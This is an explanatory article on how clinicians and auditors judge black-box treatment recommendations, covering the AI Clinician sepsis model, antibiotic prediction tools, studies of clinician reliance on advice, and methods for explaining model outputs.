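# How clinicians judge and audit black-box clinical decision support

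## What a black-box treatment recommendation is and what there is to judge

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the time of a decision. Much of it encodes published guidelines, for instance as a warning that two drugs interact. Newer systems learn from the records of past patients, and a few go beyond estimating a risk and propose a treatment, such as a volume of fluid or a particular antibiotic. The clinician then has minutes, sometimes less, to decide whether to act on the proposal, and often can't see how the software arrived at it. Hospitals, regulators and researchers who audit such a model, by checking its behaviour systematically over many cases, have more time but often can't see its reasoning either.

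### Complexity and secrecy

A black-box model is one whose user cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says this happens because the model is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. A deep neural network is usually opaque because it passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic. A vendor's risk score may be opaque only because it is secret, and could be a short formula. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, adds technical illiteracy as a separate obstacle. This matters in medicine because open code does little to help an intensive care doctor who cannot read it.

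Disclosure rules can reveal what developers keep secret about a tool, but they do almost nothing to make a complex tool easier to understand. From January 2025, the United States required federally certified health record software to give its users 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool it offered. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and what its known risks are. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule on October 26, 2026 that ends the requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) gives the aims as less burden and more flexibility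 for developers and providers. Auditors lose the most, because the attributes described each tool as a whole. A doctor who had read all 31 would still not have known why the tool gave a particular patient a particular score.

Opacity also affects whether US law treats software as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software, on conditions that the law firm Cooley sets out in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). One is that the developer intends professionals to be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, rather than rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that fails the conditions, and explains its current reading of them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm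 Covington, highlights the FDA's position that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. The FDA doesn't define "time-critical", but raising a drug dose in a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing would presumably count.

### Why treatment advice is harder to check than a diagnosis

Most research on how clinicians use these tools concerns diagnosis, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) explains why those findings may not apply to treatment. If software reads a scan as cancer, a biopsy can show whether it is right, or a panel of experts can label the image, and developers can train and test the model against that answer. Treatment advice usually can't be checked this way, because when a patient receives fluids and survives, nobody sees what a different treatment would have done.

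The gap widens when one decision follows another. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of three yes-or-no choices in intensive care: whether to ventilate, sedate, and give a drug that raises blood pressure. There are eight possible courses of treatment, but a patient's record contains only one. Comparing patients who received different courses can also mislead, because doctors treat sicker patients differently. Severely ill patients may get fluids earlier than healthier ones and still die more often, so a careless analysis would attribute the deaths to the fluids.

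Another reason outcomes are a poor guide to any single decision is that a patient can die after the best available choice or recover after a bad one. Trials and large observational studies show that some strategies are associated with lower mortality, but Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that the person deciding cannot necessarily know at the time which choice is better.

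Asking other doctors does not produce a single answer either. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave physicians difficult cases with 14 to 16 treatment options each. As a group, the physicians working without software chose an average of 7.7 different options per case. A panel of five specialists had rated the same options beforehand, and up to four options tied for best.

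### Sepsis dosing and the AI Clinician

Those cases concerned sepsis, a dysregulated response to infection that damages the body's organs. Sepsis often lowers blood pressure, which doctors treat mainly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Fluids add volume to the bloodstream, though too much can injure organs. Vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, raise the pressure by tightening blood vessels. Doctors have not settled how much of each to give or when to switch from one to the other, and practice varies widely.

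The best-known attempt to learn the answer from data is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. Researchers have since built systems on other principles, but much of the later work on auditing examines the AI Clinician.

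The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning to learn a policy, which is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state. The method looks for the policy that maximises a long-run reward over a sequence of decisions. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and followed several patients. One of them, a woman recovering in intensive care from coronary bypass surgery, can illustrate these terms.

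Her *state* is a coarse summary of her condition. The software takes 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and fluids already given, and averages or sums them over four-hour steps. It assigns her to whichever of 750 groups her numbers most resemble. A clustering algorithm formed those groups from the Boston patients. About 20 hours into her stay, she belonged to a group whose readings were mostly normal apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. The rest of the calculation uses only the group, so two patients in the same group get the same recommendation, whatever their notes contain and however they reached that group.

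An *action* combines one of five fluid levels (none, or one of four dose bands) with one of five vasopressor levels, so there are 25 possible actions. With six decisions a day, there are about 244 million possible courses of treatment in the first 24 hours.

Doctors treated her group in varying ways. The group occurred 632 times in the training data, and the doctors' most common choice, made 161 times, was about 30 millilitres of fluid, little more than it takes to keep a drip line open, and no vasopressor. The learned policy always recommends 848 millilitres of fluid for this group, plus a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Doctors had chosen that combination 6 times out of 632.

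The *reward* is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate reward for better blood pressure or urine output. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) defends this choice by arguing that improving such short-term measures can worsen survival, the outcome patients care about.

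The *transition model* predicts a patient's next state from the present state and treatment. Here it is a table of frequencies. For each group and each action, the developers counted how often past patients moved to each other group four hours later, or reached an end point (survival or death). They discarded transitions seen fewer than five times. For the bypass patient's recommended dose, the table is therefore based on at most six observed transitions.

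From these pieces the algorithm computes a *Q-value* for each action in each state, meaning the total reward to expect from giving that treatment now and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. T is the transition probability, R the reward on arrival, and V the value of continuing from s′ under the policy. The factor γ, set at 0.99, slightly shrinks later rewards, so survival ten steps away counts as about 90 instead of 100. Ignoring that shrinkage, a Q-value equals 200p − 100, where p is the probability of survival, so a Q-value of 60 corresponds to an 80% chance of survival. The algorithm starts from a random policy, computes the values, switches every state to its highest-valued action and repeats until nothing changes. The doctor would see the highest-valued action for the patient's group on the screen.

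A program can use the same parts to generate imaginary patients. It starts from the bypass patient's state, applies the policy, draws the next state from the transition model, and repeats this until it reaches an end point or has taken 20 steps. Each simulated course is called a *roll-out*.

This black box is unusual because its code is public and its finished policy is a look-up table with 750 rows. The opaque parts are the clustering and the thousands of frequencies behind each Q-value. Komorowski and colleagues ranked the variables that best predicted when the model's recommendation included a drug, but they agree that this ranking doesn't explain the recommendation for an individual patient. The doctor at the bypass patient's bed could confirm that the table lists 848 millilitres for her, but would still not know a clinical reason for that amount.

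The developers limited the damage a bad table could do by restricting its recommendations to treatments that doctors had given reasonably often. They report that the recommended action made up more than 5% of real decisions in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 where it was rarer. They also concede that four-hour intervals are coarse. In the bypass patient's record, a vasopressor changed her blood pressure within half an hour, and a four-hour average can't capture adjustments on that timescale.

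The 2018 work estimated from past records that the learned policy would save lives. Other researchers have disputed that estimate and found that some simulated patients had implausible clinical courses. The developers wrote in 2019 that the system was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device. Imperial College London later sponsored a passive evaluation in working hospitals, listed by the UK's Health Research Authority as *AI Clinician XP1*. In a follow-up, listed on Veeva's trials site as *AI Clinician XP2*, senior intensive care doctors evaluate the system in real time, with 64 planned participants. The follow-up excludes patients admitted for planned surgery, because they often receive antibiotics as a precaution without having sepsis. The bypass patient may well have been admitted for planned surgery.

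The wider field has not moved much closer to clinical use. *Leashing heterogeneous sepsis with phenotype-informed decision support modeling* (Yoon and Shah, 2026) still puts prospective studies first among the needs of this kind of sepsis model. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) finds that most reported progress across medicine is far from routine use.

### Choosing an antibiotic before the culture result

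Choosing an antibiotic is a simpler decision with a different kind of uncertainty. A laboratory has to grow the bacterium from a sample of blood, urine or other fluid to identify it, and then test which drugs stop it. This commonly takes two or three days with standard methods. A patient with sepsis cannot wait that long, so the doctor makes an *empiric* choice, picking a drug that is likely to work given the site of infection, the patient's history and the resistance common in that hospital.

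A narrow-spectrum antibiotic may not work against the bacterium causing the infection, while a broad-spectrum one, active against many species, is more likely to work but encourages resistance in the patient and in others. Models can help by predicting the probability that the infection will resist each candidate drug. *Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies* (2026) cites a review that found 12 machine-learning studies on predicting susceptibility patterns and selected another 8 on predicting resistance. It also describes an earlier system that weighed benefits, such as a shorter hospital stay, against adverse events and was designed to limit the use of broad-spectrum drugs.

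Antibiotic recommendations are easier to audit than sepsis dosing because, if a culture grows, the laboratory tests the bacterium against several drugs, including ones the patient never received. An auditor can then see whether the rejected option would have been a susceptibility-matched treatment, meaning an antibiotic to which the infecting bacteria were sensitive at the time of prescription. But the test cannot show whether the patient would have recovered faster on the other drug, or whether that drug would have led to emergent resistance, which is a new infection, during or soon after treatment, that is resistant to the drug just given.

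### Four cases of reliance

Suppose for a moment that someone does know whether a recommendation is right. There are then four possible results.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Developers and hospitals often report acceptance, the share of recommendations that clinicians follow. This measure counts right and wrong recommendations together. For example, two wards might each receive 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Doctors on the first ward follow 70 of the right ones and none of the wrong ones, while doctors on the second follow 50 of the right ones and all 20 wrong ones. Both wards have an acceptance rate of 70%, but on the second ward 20 patients get the wrong treatment because of the software.

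The 2026 sepsis experiment shows that how often doctors accept recommendations can be a poor measure of the quality of their decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues recruited 228 US critical care physicians and scored their choices against the specialists' ratings. Physicians picked one of the top-rated options 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time when shown a single recommendation. Had they followed the recommendation every time, the figure would have been 31.8%, lower than with no advice. They chose the recommended plan in only 26.8% of decisions. Unaided physicians chose the same plan 8.0% of the time without seeing the recommendation, so some apparent acceptance is coincidence.

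The experiment is weaker evidence that the advice helped, because the gap between 47.1% and 56.3% could be due to chance. The cases were also deliberately hard, and this model did badly on them.

The table leaves out some of a doctor's options, such as taking the fluid dose but changing the vasopressor, or waiting an hour to see what happens. In sepsis, nobody can fill in the rows with certainty, so researchers have to substitute something for the truth, such as a specialist panel's judgment or advice they have deliberately made wrong.

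### One recommendation, many patients, and continued use

People arguing about these systems can easily confuse three questions. A doctor needs to know whether this recommendation is sound for this patient. An auditor asks whether the model is sound across patients. A hospital that has installed the model must check whether it stays sound in use.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues audited their model on the records of 6,928 patients and estimated that its recommendations would have led to better results overall than the original doctors' decisions. This overall estimate was least informative for the patients whose doctors most needed help. The model's advantage shrank significantly among patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems, and among those for whom very different treatments all looked viable. In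 both groups, its estimated results were worse than the doctors', but the estimates were too uncertain to conclude that the model was worse.

One bad recommendation also does not show that a model is bad. When critics of the AI Clinician published one patient's course with strange-looking doses, Komorowski and colleagues objected that the doses came from a different model, and that a single example would prove little anyway because outliers are always expected. Their second point is right, but a bad recommendation is still a reason to look for others like it.

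The two kinds of judgement also differ in the time and information available. Physicians in the 2026 experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case. They had the patient's case history, including examination findings and imaging that the model did not use. An auditor may have months and thousands of records, but those records usually contain only what someone entered in a database.

Continued use raises problems that are hard to see in advance. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a learned policy may work poorly at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment shift. Doctors' behavior also changes. Zhao points out that they may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation, so the policy patients actually receive depends on both the software and the staff. Their decisions then enter the records used to train the next model.

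## How clinicians weigh a recommendation against their own plan

Clinicians have usually seen the patient or the chart before they read a treatment recommendation, and have some idea of what to do. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* cites a psychological model in which experts recognise a familiar pattern and then consider possible plans one at a time. Clinicians who already have a plan compare the recommendation with it, as they would a second opinion. If the two differ, they look for a reason, often a fact about the patient that the system doesn't have. They may then accept the recommendation, reject it, wait, or change part of it.

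### Thinking aloud over sepsis cases

In a 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues recorded how clinicians weighed an AI's recommendations against their own plans. They retrained the AI Clinician on a newer version of its original dataset and showed its recommendations to 24 intensive care clinicians: 15 attending physicians (the most senior grade), six advanced practice providers and three fellows in training. Each clinician talked through the records of four real patients, the first without advice and the other three with it. They chose separately for fluids and vasopressors whether to start or increase the treatment, stop or decrease it, or leave it unchanged.

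The researchers chose moments when the model's recommendation differed from what doctors had most often done for similar patients. The study is therefore useful for understanding such disagreement, but it provides little evidence of how often clinicians would follow such a system on an ordinary day.

From the transcripts, the researchers sorted the clinicians into four groups.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with advice | Not influenced | Partly adopted | Fully adopted |
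|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Rely | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The seven clinicians who ignored the advice were mostly confident in their own plan. In three of their 21 decisions they never mentioned the recommendation, though it was on the screen. In the rest, they tended to criticise it and keep their own assessment. For one patient with very high blood sugar, the model recommended a vasopressor and 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours. The clinician thought the patient was losing a lot of fluid in her urine and rejected both parts. The advice could still influence how clinicians in this group thought. One kept to a plan of fluids alone but admitted to thinking harder than usual about vasopressors, which a record of orders would not show.

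The three clinicians in the "consider" group accepted or rejected the recommendation as a whole, depending mainly on how unsure they were. The two who relied on it accepted at least part of it every time and often stressed that it was based on objective data.

Negotiating was the most common pattern, seen in 12 clinicians. They treated the recommendation as separate proposals about which treatment to give, how much and when. One decided to follow a recommendation for vasopressors, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and added some. Another agreed with a small dose of norepinephrine but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. The group was more willing to follow surprising advice when the patient looked stable. They also rated the advice as more useful than the other groups did (4.6 versus 2.8 on a seven-point scale).

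Overall, the clinicians' choices matched the model's about 42% of the time with advice (roughly 30 of 72 decisions) and 33% without it. In the transcripts, clinicians changed a plan to fit the recommendation completely in only 12 of the advised decisions, so most of the matches were probably choices they would have made anyway.

### What clinicians check the advice against

Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. They mentioned ultrasound, and raising the patient's legs to see whether extra fluid would help. One said that if the software's fluid recommendation differed from their own plan, they would do both tests and then choose the volume. Others wanted to see how ill the patient looked. Clinicians could do none of this in the study, because they had only roughly the same information as the model. The study therefore can't show how often a bedside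 test would have settled the disagreement, or whether the result would have supported the clinician's plan or the model's recommendation.

Clinicians also compared the advice with guidelines and with their own habits. Eight expected it to follow the standard sequence for a septic patient with low blood pressure: about 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, then vasopressors if the pressure stays low. Five, mostly experienced, judged it against their own practice. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (2025), a review of qualitative studies, reports the same preference for customary practice and adds that experience with recent patients influences how clinicians judge new advice.

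Comparing a recommendation with usual practice is a quick way to catch implausible advice. One clinician said a 75-millilitre dose was "like sprinkling water on her", and the developers' dose bands look odd beside normal practice. But the comparison also counts against real improvements, because the AI Clinician is meant to find treatments better than the usual ones and so must sometimes depart from them. Several participants dismissed starting vasopressors early out of hand, though some evidence favours it.

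### Following half of a joint recommendation

The AI Clinician assigns each Q-value to a combination of fluid and vasopressor doses, not to either dose alone. Suppose the model estimates an 80% chance of survival with a large volume of fluid plus a vasopressor, and 76% with the doctor's own plan of little fluid and no vasopressor. If the doctor compromises by giving the large volume without the vasopressor, that is a third treatment, and the model might estimate its chance of survival at 70%, lower than for either of the others. A doctor whose screen shows only the recommended combination can't see that the compromise scores worse.

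The model may have no estimate for treatment combinations that doctors rarely gave. Its actions also don't include conditional plans, such as "fluids now, and a vasopressor in two hours if the pressure hasn't risen". Tests on past records estimate what would happen if doctors followed the model's policy, so they don't evaluate the treatment a patient gets when the doctor chooses a different plan. The only evaluation of that treatment is the doctor's own judgement at the time.

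A compromise between the recommendation and a clinician's own plan may still be a good treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues could check this in the 2026 experiment because their specialist panel had rated every option. They called a plan "adjacent" if it matched the recommendation on one treatment and was one step away on the other. When the advice was good, physicians who received it chose adjacent plans 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for physicians without advice. When the advice was poor, physicians who received it chose adjacent plans 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for those without advice, though this difference could be due to chance. With poor advice, adjacent plans were far more likely than more distant ones to be top-rated.

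The researchers call this "advice adaptation", and think that disagreeing with a recommendation made physicians look at the case again. One participant reported spending longer on the patient because it felt as if someone was "watching over me judging my decision". The explanation is plausible, but the experiment used only six cases. If the specialists' preferred plans happened to be close to the model's poor ones, physicians who chose them would score well whether or not the advice had influenced them. Physicians also switched to the recommended plan itself about as readily when it was poor as when it was good, which looks like over-reliance.

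Physicians chose a top-rated plan 56.3% of the time when shown a single recommendation, compared with 47.9% when shown two or three options to consider and 42.9% when shown treatments to avoid. The researchers had expected the two looser formats to protect independent thinking, but some physicians were frustrated at being offered opposing options with similar confidence. When the list of treatments to avoid wrongly included good ones, physicians chose those treatments only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice.

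### Measuring influence on a dose

Because a dose can move part of the way towards the advice, researchers need something finer than a count of acceptances. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, use a formula from earlier work by Yaniv and colleagues:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

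If a doctor plans to give fluid at 100 ml/h, sees advice to give 300 and settles on 150, they have moved 50 ml/h of the 200 ml/h between their plan and the advice, so the influence score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means they followed it completely. A doctor who moves away from the advice gets a negative score.

The formula gives no score when the doctor's plan already matches the advice, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, the score can be inflated. For example, a plan of 100 ml/h, advice of 110 and a final dose of 130 give a score of 3. Averages can also mislead, because a group scores 0.5 whether half the doctors adopt the advice and half ignore it or all of them move halfway towards it.

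The measure also handles only one drug at a time. A doctor who follows the fluid recommendation fully and the vasopressor recommendation not at all scores 1 for fluid and 0 for vasopressor, and neither score describes the combination. If the doctor is asked only for the dose to give now, the measure doesn't capture a decision to delay treatment. A doctor who rethinks the case and then confirms the original plan scores 0, the same as one who never read the advice.

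The score doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. In Festor and colleagues' simulation at Imperial College London, the score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, although doctors were much more willing to stop unsafe advice. Equal scores can also carry different risks. A doctor who moves a quarter of the way towards the recommended dose adds 50 ml/h if the recommendation is 200 ml/h above their own plan, but 500 ml/h if it is 2,000 ml/h above.

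The formula needs an initial dose, but doctors don't ordinarily write one down before looking at advice. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing doctors who see advice with others who don't. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) did this in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, with 86 intensive care doctors who each prescribed for 16 patients. Seeing the AI Clinician's suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml/h compared with seeing no advice. Seeing other doctors' prescriptions shifted them by 70 ml/h, which was not statistically significant.

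In the same study, doctors' doses varied more when the suggested dose was higher than usual, and less when it was lower. Hospitals sometimes buy decision support to make practice more uniform. On this evidence, a system that often recommends more treatment than usual could make practice less uniform.

### Decisions with no halfway point

Switching a patient from intravenous to oral antibiotics is closer to a yes-or-no decision. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals 12 written cases of patients on intravenous antibiotics and asked whether each patient was ready to switch. For some cases the clinicians saw only the standard information, and for others they also saw a model's advice, with explanations available.

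Many decisions were the same with or without the advice, as was the time taken. Clinicians could identify wrong advice and ignore it. When explanations were available, clinicians used them only 9% of the time. Where the advice made a statistically significant difference, clinicians were less likely to switch a patient, with an odds ratio of 0.13. If half of clinicians would otherwise have switched a patient, about 12% would do so at that ratio. The odds ratio is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.50.

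Clinicians may need little persuading to leave a patient on intravenous treatment because it feels safe, which could explain the lopsided effect. In England, however, the more common problem may be switching too late. According to *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*, 19% of patients there stay on intravenous antibiotics despite meeting the criteria for a switch, which can prolong their stay and expose them to bloodstream infections from the catheter. A system that influences doctors only when it recommends waiting would worsen these delays, even if each recommendation were defensible.

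Clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made one in three wrong. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 0, 0.5 or 1.

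| | Mean score of clinicians' choices |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Right recommendation | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation | 0.299 |

The drop in clinicians' scores after wrong advice was statistically significant, but the gain after right advice was not. Across right and wrong advice, they scored 0.356, practically the same as with no help. They would have scored 0.667 if they had followed every recommendation. So the same clinicians relied too little on good advice and too much on bad advice.

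These results are hard to reconcile with those of Bolton and colleagues, and differences between the experiments allow several explanations. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media and asked them to choose among many drugs, where a weak option can look reasonable. A doctor who partly trusts a sepsis recommendation can give part of the recommended fluid, whereas someone choosing between two antidepressants cannot compromise in this way. How easily clinicians can spot an error probably also depends on the error, so it is risky to conclude from 12 cases that clinicians generally ignore wrong advice.

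### What clinicians say builds trust

Clinicians often tell researchers that being able to understand these systems would make them trust them. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11. In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding an AI system's outputs increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. One emergency physician described "trust, but verify" as the right attitude.

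Trust also depended on the patient. Three quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Yet the five clinicians who discussed a case of septic shock in detail were more sceptical about routine first steps, such as initial fluids, than about later fluids and the choice of vasopressor. They may have felt they needed no help where a protocol already existed, though five people are too few to settle this. Antibiotic selection was the most popular use in the survey, chosen 41 times, against 18 for managing vasopressors.

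Only 22 of the 57 participants had used AI in clinical practice, and the interviews relied on mock alerts. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 17 clinicians (nurses, physicians and one physician assistant) at two hospitals with a live system. The system uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to predict which patients will deteriorate, and displays the risk as green, yellow or red.

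These clinicians judged the system's accuracy mainly by whether it agreed with them. They trusted it more when its prediction matched their own impression of a patient and less when it didn't, although some treated the colour-coded prediction as one more piece of information and accepted occasional misses. Nobody asked for an accuracy statistic unprompted, but they wanted published studies and colleagues' stories about patients the system had helped identify.

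Agreement with the clinician is a poor test of a system meant to catch what the clinician has missed. Suppose a doctor is right about 70% of patients and a model about 80%, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they will disagree about 38% of patients, and the model will be right in 63% of those disagreements. A doctor who trusts the model less after each disagreement will therefore lose trust mostly because of cases where the model was right. Judging a model by agreement can also distort the data it receives. Some nurses told Schwartz and colleagues that they had changed how they documented patients, or would do so, to make the score match their own impression.

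### What they do

Clinicians' stated views only weakly predict their prescribing. Before their experiment, Nagendran and colleagues asked the 86 participating doctors about their attitudes to AI. Enthusiasts' doses were barely closer to the recommended doses than sceptics' were. The correlation between enthusiasm and distance from the advice was about −0.08 for both drugs, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations also did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

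In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians more familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more helpful but relied on them less. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. They were also more confident in their choices, though those choices were worse. Perhaps they liked the idea of the software but trusted themselves more; Jacobs and colleagues did not test why.

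There is a similar gap between how much clinicians say they value explanations and how much they use them. All 57 clinicians at Emory rated transparency as important or very important, while the UK clinicians deciding on antibiotics seldom used the explanations they had. The two groups faced different tasks in different countries, so these results don't prove that clinicians are inconsistent. A doctor can reasonably want explanations to be available for the rare case that looks wrong without reading them every time. Still, a hospital that chooses a system because its staff say they would trust it has learned little about how they would use it.

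### Seniority

Senior clinicians tend to express less trust in AI advice, but the evidence on whether they follow it less often is mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), a review across many medical fields, found five studies of expertise and attitudes, and in four of them experts trusted AI less or thought it less helpful. Of 11 studies of clinicians' behaviour, four found that experts followed the advice less often and seven found no clear relationship.

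The sepsis studies mostly show no relationship between clinicians' experience and whether they follow the advice. In the 2023 think-aloud study, both clinicians who relied on the advice were attending physicians, but so were five of the seven who ignored it. In Nagendran and colleagues' study, years of experience had no association with following the fluid advice. For vasopressors, more experienced doctors were very slightly closer to the recommended dose, but experience accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

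In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images, then saw a model's answer and could change their own. When the two differed, professors accepted the model's answer in 65.8% of cases, compared with 79.7% for junior residents and 84.0% for senior residents. The professors' greater independence did not help them especially, because their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the model's answer. No one can do the same count for sepsis doses, so it is unclear whether a senior doctor who refuses a recommended dose is using good judgment or following habit.

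Seniority may affect what doctors do with their doubts more than whether they reject a recommendation. In the Imperial College simulation, Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior physicians in how often they would stop the software's advice, but juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% of the time against 28%), which may not be possible for a junior doctor on a night shift.

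## Whether explanations help clinicians catch bad advice

Some decision support systems explain why the model produced a given output for a given patient. Developers hope that these explanations will help doctors tell good advice from bad. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, break this process into steps. The doctor sees unsafe advice, reads the explanation, finds that it is deficient or doesn't justify the advice, and rejects the advice. Any of these steps can fail. Doctors may not read the explanation; the UK clinicians deciding on antibiotics used explanations only 9% of the time. The explanation may also look reasonable when the advice is wrong.

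### How the explanations are made

*Feature importance* ranks a model's inputs by how much each contributed to the output. A common method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players who earned them together. Suppose a model predicts the risk of death from blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. One patient has low blood pressure and high lactate.

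| What the model knows about this patient | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 20% (the average for all patients) |
| Blood pressure only | 30% |
| Lactate only | 35% |
| Both | 60% |

SHAP splits the 40-point rise from 20% to 60% between blood pressure and lactate. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 10 points and lactate then adds 30. In the other order, lactate adds 15 and blood pressure 25. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives blood pressure 17.5 points and lactate 22.5.

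Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the predictions. This can produce impossible patients, such as one whose average blood pressure is higher than the peak. The number of combinations of inputs also grows quickly. The AI Clinician's 48 variables would give about 281 trillion, so the software usually estimates from a sample of them or uses a shortcut.

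A ranking like this can expose an input that should be irrelevant or a typing error, such as a lactate of 4.0 entered as 40, which would probably rank first. It is much less useful for checking a dose. High lactate may be a good reason to treat the patient, but it doesn't show whether the right amount of fluid is 250 millilitres or 848. For scans and X-rays, the equivalent is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the output.

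*Similar training cases* are past patients whose records the advice is based on. The software can pick the patients with the closest readings, or estimate which records would change the output most if they were removed. For the bypass patient, the AI Clinician's recommended dose depended on at most six observed transitions. A doctor who could see them might ask whether any came from patients who had just had heart surgery. That would be a useful check, but a few selected cases can't show how everyone else who received the dose fared.

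The *value gap* is the difference between the Q-values of the advised dose and an alternative. Suppose the Q-values are 60 for the advice and 56 for the doctor's own plan, or about 80% and 78% chances of survival. Even by the model's estimates, the doctor gives up little by keeping the plan. A doctor who wants to follow only half of a joint recommendation could also see the model's estimate for that compromise.

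The gap is only as reliable as the Q-values, and the highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high. If all 25 actions really gave a 75% chance of survival, and each estimate had an independent random error of about five percentage points, the highest estimate would average about 85%, and the screen would show a clear advantage for an action that was no better than the others.

The *predicted change in mortality* expresses the effect of following the advice in terms doctors already use, such as a fall in the risk of death from 22% to 19% at the advised dose. A very large predicted benefit from one hour's change in fluid should make clinicians suspicious. A believable figure can still be wrong. If a model adjusts poorly for severity, it may overestimate the benefit of low vasopressor doses, because patients who need little vasopressor are more likely to survive anyway. A roll-out also simulates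 the patient's course leading to the predicted outcome.

All four kinds of explanation can reveal weak evidence or a strange reason for the advice. But they usually come from the same model and records as the advice, so an explanation that agrees with it is not a second opinion.

### The Imperial College simulation

In the Imperial College simulation, Festor and colleagues put 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a room with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour, before and after seeing advice on a large screen with all four explanations at once. The researchers had invented the advice and its explanations. For each physician, four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme over- or underdosing. One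 unsafe recommendation sharply raised the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

The physicians also said whether they would stop each recommendation if it were about to reach the patient automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including requests for a senior or second opinion, they would have stopped or escalated 92% of the unsafe ones. They would therefore not have stopped about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and would not have sought another opinion on about six of those.

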